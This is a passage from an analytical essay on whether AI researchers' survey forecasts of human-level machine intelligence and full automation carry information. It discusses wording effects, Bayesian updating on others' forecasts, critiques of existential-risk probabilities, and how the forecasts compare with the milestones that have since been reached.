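The panel's combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues tested the formats separately and found a significant change only in the fixed-years group, whose probabilities fell by half or more. Those probabilities should have risen if respondents had kept to their 2016 dates, because by 2019 each period ended three years later, and stayed the same if respondents had been signalling that AI was still as far away as before.

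These results don't show how stable each person's answer was. A group's median can stay the same while half its members move their dates earlier and the other half move them later. Three years is also long enough for people to change their minds for good reasons. A retest after a month, with the format changed for half the panel, would be more informative.

Choices between bets would provide different evidence. The organisers could offer researchers two bets with the same prize, one that pays if HLMI arrives by 2047 and one that pays if a ball drawn from the urn with 30 red balls in 100 is red. A researcher with a credence of 0.5 in HLMI by 2047 should normally choose the HLMI bet, and one with a credence of 0.15 should choose the urn. The organisers should offer the choice some time after the survey, since people might otherwise choose whatever matches the number they have just written.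 If people's answers don't predict their choices, the answers probably don't reflect the confidence people act on.

The organisers could also explain to a researcher why HLMI entails FAOL. If she meant "50%" and "15%" to state her confidence, she should see a mistake and revise at least one. If they expressed attitudes, she could reasonably stand by both, because being hopeful about machine intelligence is consistent with being wary of full automation. A respondent who had just filled in the form might accept whichever correction the interviewer suggested, then give conflicting answers again a month later.

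## Whether the answers carry information even if they are not credences

If a researcher accepts a correction and then gives conflicting answers again a month later, her answers probably aren't settled credences. They could still be useful to someone else. A barometer has no beliefs, but it helps people forecast the weather because its needle falls more often before a wet day than before a dry one. Survey answers would be similarly useful if researchers tended to give earlier dates when HLMI really was closer, whatever state of mind produced those answers.

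### What makes an answer uninformative

Lindley and colleagues call this way of using answers the external approach. Unlike in the internal approach, the investigator doesn't try to estimate the respondent's credences. She starts with her own probability for a proposition A, learns that the respondent has given the answer *q*, and updates by Bayes' theorem:

p(A given q) ∝ p(q given A) × p(A).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The investigator does the same calculation for "not A" and scales the two results so that they add up to 1. The effect of the answer depends entirely on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the respondent was to answer *q* if A is true than if A is false. If the ratio is 2, an investigator who began at 50% ends at 67%. If it is 1, she ends where she began. An answer *q* is therefore uninformative about A when

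p(q given A) = p(q given not A).

The answer "50% by 2047" would carry no information about whether HLMI arrives by 2047 if researchers were equally likely to give it either way.

This definition doesn't require answers to be credences or to be coherent. Whether an answer meets it depends on what the investigator already knows. If a researcher bases her answer entirely on a news story, the answer adds nothing for an investigator who has read the story, though it could help one who hasn't.

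A numerical example from Lindley and colleagues shows how far an answer can move an investigator. Suppose she gives rain a 50% chance and considers a certain forecaster moderately skilled. If it is going to rain, she expects the forecaster's true log-odds to be around 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance of rain. If it will stay dry, she expects them to be around −1, or 27%. In both cases they vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecaster then states them with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The variance of the stated log-odds is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, and when the forecaster states log-odds of *q*, the investigator's own become

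2q / 1.25 = 1.6q.

A stated probability of 67% has log-odds of 0.7, so the investigator's log-odds become 1.12, a probability of 75%. If the forecaster had said 82%, her probability would be 92%. She ends up more confident than the forecaster because she expects this forecaster to be too cautious. On the internal approach, the same assumptions change the 67% only to 66%, because there the investigator is correcting an error in reporting, not estimating whether it will rain.

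The external approach also works for incoherent answers. In another of their examples, someone gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 30% chance. The investigator assumes a smaller reporting error this time and raises her own probability for the event from 50% to 77%.

For the worked pair, suppose the investigator treats HLMI and FAOL by 2047 as a single event and keeps the numbers from the rain example. The two answers, 50% and 15%, have log-odds of 0 and −1.73. Her own log-odds become

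2 × (0 − 1.73) / (2 × 1² + 0.5²) ≈ −1.54,

so she moves from 50% to about 18%. But if she thinks the FAOL question lowers everyone's log-odds by 1.73, she first corrects the 15% to 50%, and then the two answers leave her where she started. The incoherence doesn't stop her from updating in either case. What she needs is a view about how the answers depend on the question and on the facts.

### Two invented respondents

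Lindley and colleagues mention a meteorologist who always gives a 60% chance of rain before wet days and a 40% chance before dry ones. The forecasts are poorly calibrated, but anyone who knows the pattern can use them to predict rain with certainty.

An incoherent respondent could be just as easy to decode. Suppose that if HLMI is going to arrive by 2047, Ines writes 50% for HLMI by that year and 15% for FAOL, and if it isn't, she writes 40% and 5%. Both pairs are incoherent, and a gambler could make a Dutch book against her at either. But an investigator who knew her habits could tell from her answers whether HLMI would arrive by 2047.

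Tom writes 50% for HLMI and 60% for FAOL. His answers are coherent, but he would write the same numbers however the future turns out, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and an investigator learns nothing about the future from them.

Real respondents must fall somewhere between the two. It is hard to tell where, because nobody knows how often researchers would have written "50%" if HLMI were further away. Lindley and colleagues consider estimating this frequency the main practical obstacle to their method. A weather forecaster has a record of hundreds of days, but HLMI can arrive only once, so an investigator has to rely on less direct evidence, such as how answers change with wording and with news, and how well researchers have predicted narrower milestones.

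### How far wording can move an answer

Grace and colleagues accept that the wording effects in their survey count against the accuracy of the answers. If a seemingly unimportant change in a question greatly changes the responses, they write, then even the aggregate answer to a particular question is probably not an accurate guide. They add that respondents disagree so much that only a limited number can be close to the truth. But they point out that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate, and they leave open how informative the aggregate forecasts are.

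An inaccurate answer can still be informative, as the meteorologist shows. The concession is more damaging for an investigator who doesn't know which way each wording biases the answers. She can't tell whether to raise the FAOL answers, lower the HLMI answers or do some of both, and her conclusion about 2047 depends on that choice.

The most extreme case that Grace and colleagues cite comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed the same group examples of known odds, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused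 by AI, which are lower than the percentage answers by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites the 750,000-fold drop as proof that wording can bias answers this much. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report Bouchard criticised, replied that the drop reflects a problem with measuring low probabilities and shouldn't be confused with the general influence of wording. Murphy also warned against the view that "the existence of noise implies the nonexistence of signal".

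Murphy's distinction seems right. A percentage scale offers few natural answers between 0 and 1%, so someone who considers extinction very unlikely may write "1%" or "5%" because they see no smaller option. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Timeline questions mostly ask about probabilities nearer the middle of the scale, where wording can change the answers less. The largest effect in the AI survey's raw medians, between 30% for HLMI within 20 years and 2% for FAOL, changes the odds by a factor of about 21, which is a serious discrepancy but far smaller than 750,000.

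Nobody knows how much experts' estimates of extinction risk would fall under the second format. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. In the discussion below it, an employee of the institute suggested that the format would affect experts less because most already had views on the subject. A reader replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could still be huge among people who are much less susceptible.

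### Whether the numbers have any basis

A respondent could give the same answer however a question is worded and still know nothing about the future. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that probabilities of human extinction from AI have no adequate basis. They hold that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

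The forecaster can reason from past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. This requires a reference class of sufficiently similar events, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI has none. The forecaster can also derive the probability from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics that relates them to large ones. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Without past cases or a model, the forecaster has only personal judgement, which amounts to "feelings dressed up as numbers".

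A good track record could still give us a reason to trust someone's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can acquire one for very rare events. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who knows it too but never says less than 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under one based on squared errors. They also doubt that combining many forecasts helps, since most forecasters may share the same biases. They mention criticism of the AI Impacts survey for non-response bias.

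Their conclusion concerns extinction and public policy, and they don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity. The argument about rare events is weak when applied to timelines. Suppose each milestone in a set has an even chance of arriving by a certain date, and one researcher gives every milestone 50% while another gives every one 15%. With logarithmic scoring, about 20 independent milestones would give the first researcher a 95% chance of the better score. AI milestones aren't independent, because one advance can bring several within reach, so in practice it would take more than 20, but not a hundred million.

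The argument about reference classes applies much more directly to HLMI, since no technology has ever taken over all human work. Researchers may know nothing that is connected closely enough with HLMI's arrival date to make their answers depend on it, in which case the likelihood ratio would be close to one. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year, and whose excellent record on elections is no reason to believe it. Similarly, a researcher who correctly predicted when machines would write a school essay might have no special insight into when they will be able to do all human work.

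Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people make claims about the future anyway, and that numbers are clearer than phrases such as "very unlikely". Hickman also rejects the complaint that a repeat of the institute's tournament might produce different numbers, because forecasts should change when there is news. In mid-December 2021, users of Metaculus, the forecasting website where Hickman worked, gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 a 34% chance. They raised this to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Hickman adds that we can already check who keeps being wrong about AI in the short run.

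One successful forecast is weak evidence about forecasting in general, and a war resembles past events more than HLMI does. Hickman's point about changing numbers also answers only part of the complaint, because Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned changes in wording as well as the passage of time. A forecast may be informative if it changes with the news, but not because it changes with the wording.

The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), was blunter, and attributed the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology. A Bayesian can assign a probability to an unprecedented event, but a Bayesian who hears someone else's probability still needs a reason to think that it depends on the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor were asking for that reason.

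### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The best evidence that the AI survey's answers depend on something besides wording is the change between its two latest editions, which used the same questions. Over about fourteen months, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. Grace and colleagues tested both shifts among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format, using a method that limits the influence of extreme answers. Chance alone would rarely produce changes that large (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for FAOL).

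Narrower forecasts moved in the same direction. Dates became earlier for all four named occupations and for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both editions, and later for the other 11. On average, the tasks' dates moved one year earlier. If respondents had repeated the 2022 waiting times, the dates would have moved about one year later, so the average wait fell by around two years.

The 2023 edition also covered four more publication venues, which could have changed the results, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. The 48-year shift for FAOL looks larger than it is because the curve is so flat around 50%. The date for a 10% chance of FAOL moved by 13 years, and the date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved by two.

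These shifts are compatible with large wording effects. The HLMI question may make people answer too early, or the FAOL question may make them answer too late. If the bias stays about the same from year to year, changes in the dates can be informative even if the dates themselves are not, just as a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high still shows whether a room is getting warmer.

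It is less clear what the changes are informative about. ChatGPT appeared between the two editions, and so did two widely signed public letters about the risks of AI. Suppose a year of striking progress is 60% likely if HLMI will arrive by 2047 and 40% likely if it won't, and researchers move their dates earlier if and only if they have just seen such a year. The likelihood ratio of that shift is 1.5, so an investigator who began at 50% and knew nothing else about AI should move to 60%. An investigator who had followed the progress herself would already have made that update, and would learn from the shift only to the extent that researchers understood the progress better than she did or knew of developments she had missed.

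Earlier changes in researchers' dates also fit badly with the idea that the dates follow progress. Language models improved greatly between 2016 and 2022, but the 2022 date for HLMI was only one year earlier than the 2016 date, and the date for FAOL was more than 25 years later. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys.

### Forecasts checked against events

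Some of the survey's milestones have since arrived. Alexander lists the median dates from 2016 and 2022 next to the years in which, in the opinion of Alexander and other judges, machines reached each one. The last row adds a milestone that machines had reached by 2026:

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
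| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The 2016 forecasts looked good when Alexander wrote in 2023, with respondents too early on six milestones and too late on six. The 2022 forecasts did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median respondent expected and none arrived later. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT, released three months after the 2022 survey closed, met five milestones that respondents had put between four and ten years away.

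The mathematics forecasts have fared worst. In 2023 the aggregate forecast was that AI would be able to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Both mathematical milestones had therefore arrived within three years of the survey, so respondents were wrong to expect a bestseller two decades before them, whenever AI becomes able to write one.

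Other forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, though experts did so less than superforecasters. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the relevant fields 8.6%.

Forecasts that are consistently too late can still be informative. If every milestone arrived in half the time that respondents predicted, an investigator could halve the predicted times and get accurate dates. The error about novels and theorems is more serious because scaling every prediction by the same factor doesn't change the order of the milestones. It suggests that researchers misjudged which kinds of work are hard for machines, and a forecast about *all* kinds of work depends heavily on that judgement.

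Some evidence suggests that the answers do carry information. Of the dates Alexander compares, the one for publishable theorems moved the most between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2066 to 2037. Both dates were too late, but the error fell from 40 years to 11. Respondents in 2022 apparently knew something about machines and mathematics that respondents in 2016 did not.

### Which question version came closer

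The fixed-probabilities format generally produces earlier dates than the fixed-years format, so a run of early arrivals ought to favour it. For a few milestones we can compare the two formats directly, using the separate 2016 medians that Zhang and colleagues tabulate for most of them and those that Alexander gives for classifying images:

| Milestone | Reached | Date of a 50% chance (fixed probabilities) | Chance by 2026 (fixed years) |
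|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | 2019 | 2019 | 70% |
| Sort images into new classes | 2021 | 2020 | 50% |
| Transcribe accented speech | 2022 | 2026 | 70% |
| Write a history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 25% |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2026 | 2066 | 5% |

All five had arrived by the end of 2026, so the better format for each is the one that gave it a higher probability by then. The fixed-probabilities format does better on the essay, because a 50% chance by 2023 implies at least 50% by 2026, compared with 25% in the other format. It also does narrowly better on the images. The fixed-years format does better on transcription, with 70% against 50%. For poker and the theorems, a 50% date isn't enough to work out the probability for 2026, so neither format is clearly better.

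Two wins to one is weak evidence, especially when each median comes from a small group. The comparison also favors early predictions because it includes only milestones that have been reached, and someone who answered "next year" to every question would do very well on those. The fixed-probabilities respondents had also expected machines to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020, which still hadn't happened in 2023.

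A fair test would include every milestone, whether or not machines had reached it, and would score the individual answers instead of the medians. The organisers have published the anonymised data, so other researchers could run this test. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used a design that would be even better for comparing formats. Its 1,147 participants forecast quantities on various topics, and each person answered two sets of questions twice, once in each format, so a difference between a person's answers in the two formats can't come from a difference between groups of people.

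Narrow milestones can't settle whether the HLMI or the FAOL version is closer to the truth, because each milestone was described in only one way. The early arrival of the mathematics gives little support to HLMI, the version with the earlier date, because both versions also require machines to do nursing and plumbing, and fast progress in mathematics is only weak evidence about those.

### Reasons for keeping the forecasts

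Alexander considers replacing all such forecasts with "we don't know" and gives three reasons against it. The first is that the forecasts have contained some information in the past. The order in which respondents to the 2022 survey expected machines to master the tasks had a correlation of between 0.1 and 0.2 with the actual order. Alexander calls this abysmal but notes that it is above zero. Metaculus forecasts about AI have done better, clearly beating a simple statistical rule, though by less than the site's forecasts on other subjects.

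A correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 is too small to rely on, because with 32 milestones, luck alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.18, positive or negative. We can also use Alexander's table to compare each of the nine milestones that machines had reached by 2023 with each of the other 23. Respondents gave the reached milestone an earlier date in about 67% of these pairs, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, and luck would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. These results are consistent with the answers containing a little information, but they don't rule out that the answers contain none.

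Alexander's second reason is that "better than literally zero information" is an easy standard to meet. Most people would say that AI is more likely to surpass humans at everything 20 years from now than 20 seconds or 20 millennia from now, and those opinions are already forecasts. This is true, but it doesn't show that a survey is worth running. An investigator already knows that HLMI won't arrive in 20 seconds, so by the definition above an answer that rules this out is uninformative to her. The survey has to help with questions she finds difficult, such as whether to expect HLMI in 15 years or in 50.

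The third reason is that people without a forecast may fill the gap with a guess. Someone who hears "we don't know that it will be soon" may conclude that it will be late, or vice versa. Alexander thinks the same thing happens when people dismiss a forecast as too hasty or too cautious and substitute their own guess. The forecasters had usually already thought about their biases, whereas the critic made up a correction on the spot. Alexander's best guess in 2023 was that AI able to do anything humans can do would arrive in 10 to 40 years.

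Under the external approach, investigators make this kind of correction from a record rather than a hunch. By late 2026 they had such a record. Since 2022, AI researchers' predicted dates had been too late far more often than too early for the milestones that machines had reached, and decades too late for mathematics. This gives an investigator some reason to move the researchers' HLMI date earlier, though the record is partly skewed because early arrivals are counted first. How far to move it depends on whether errors about essays and theorems carry over to a milestone that covers every kind of work, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about reference classes still applies to that question.
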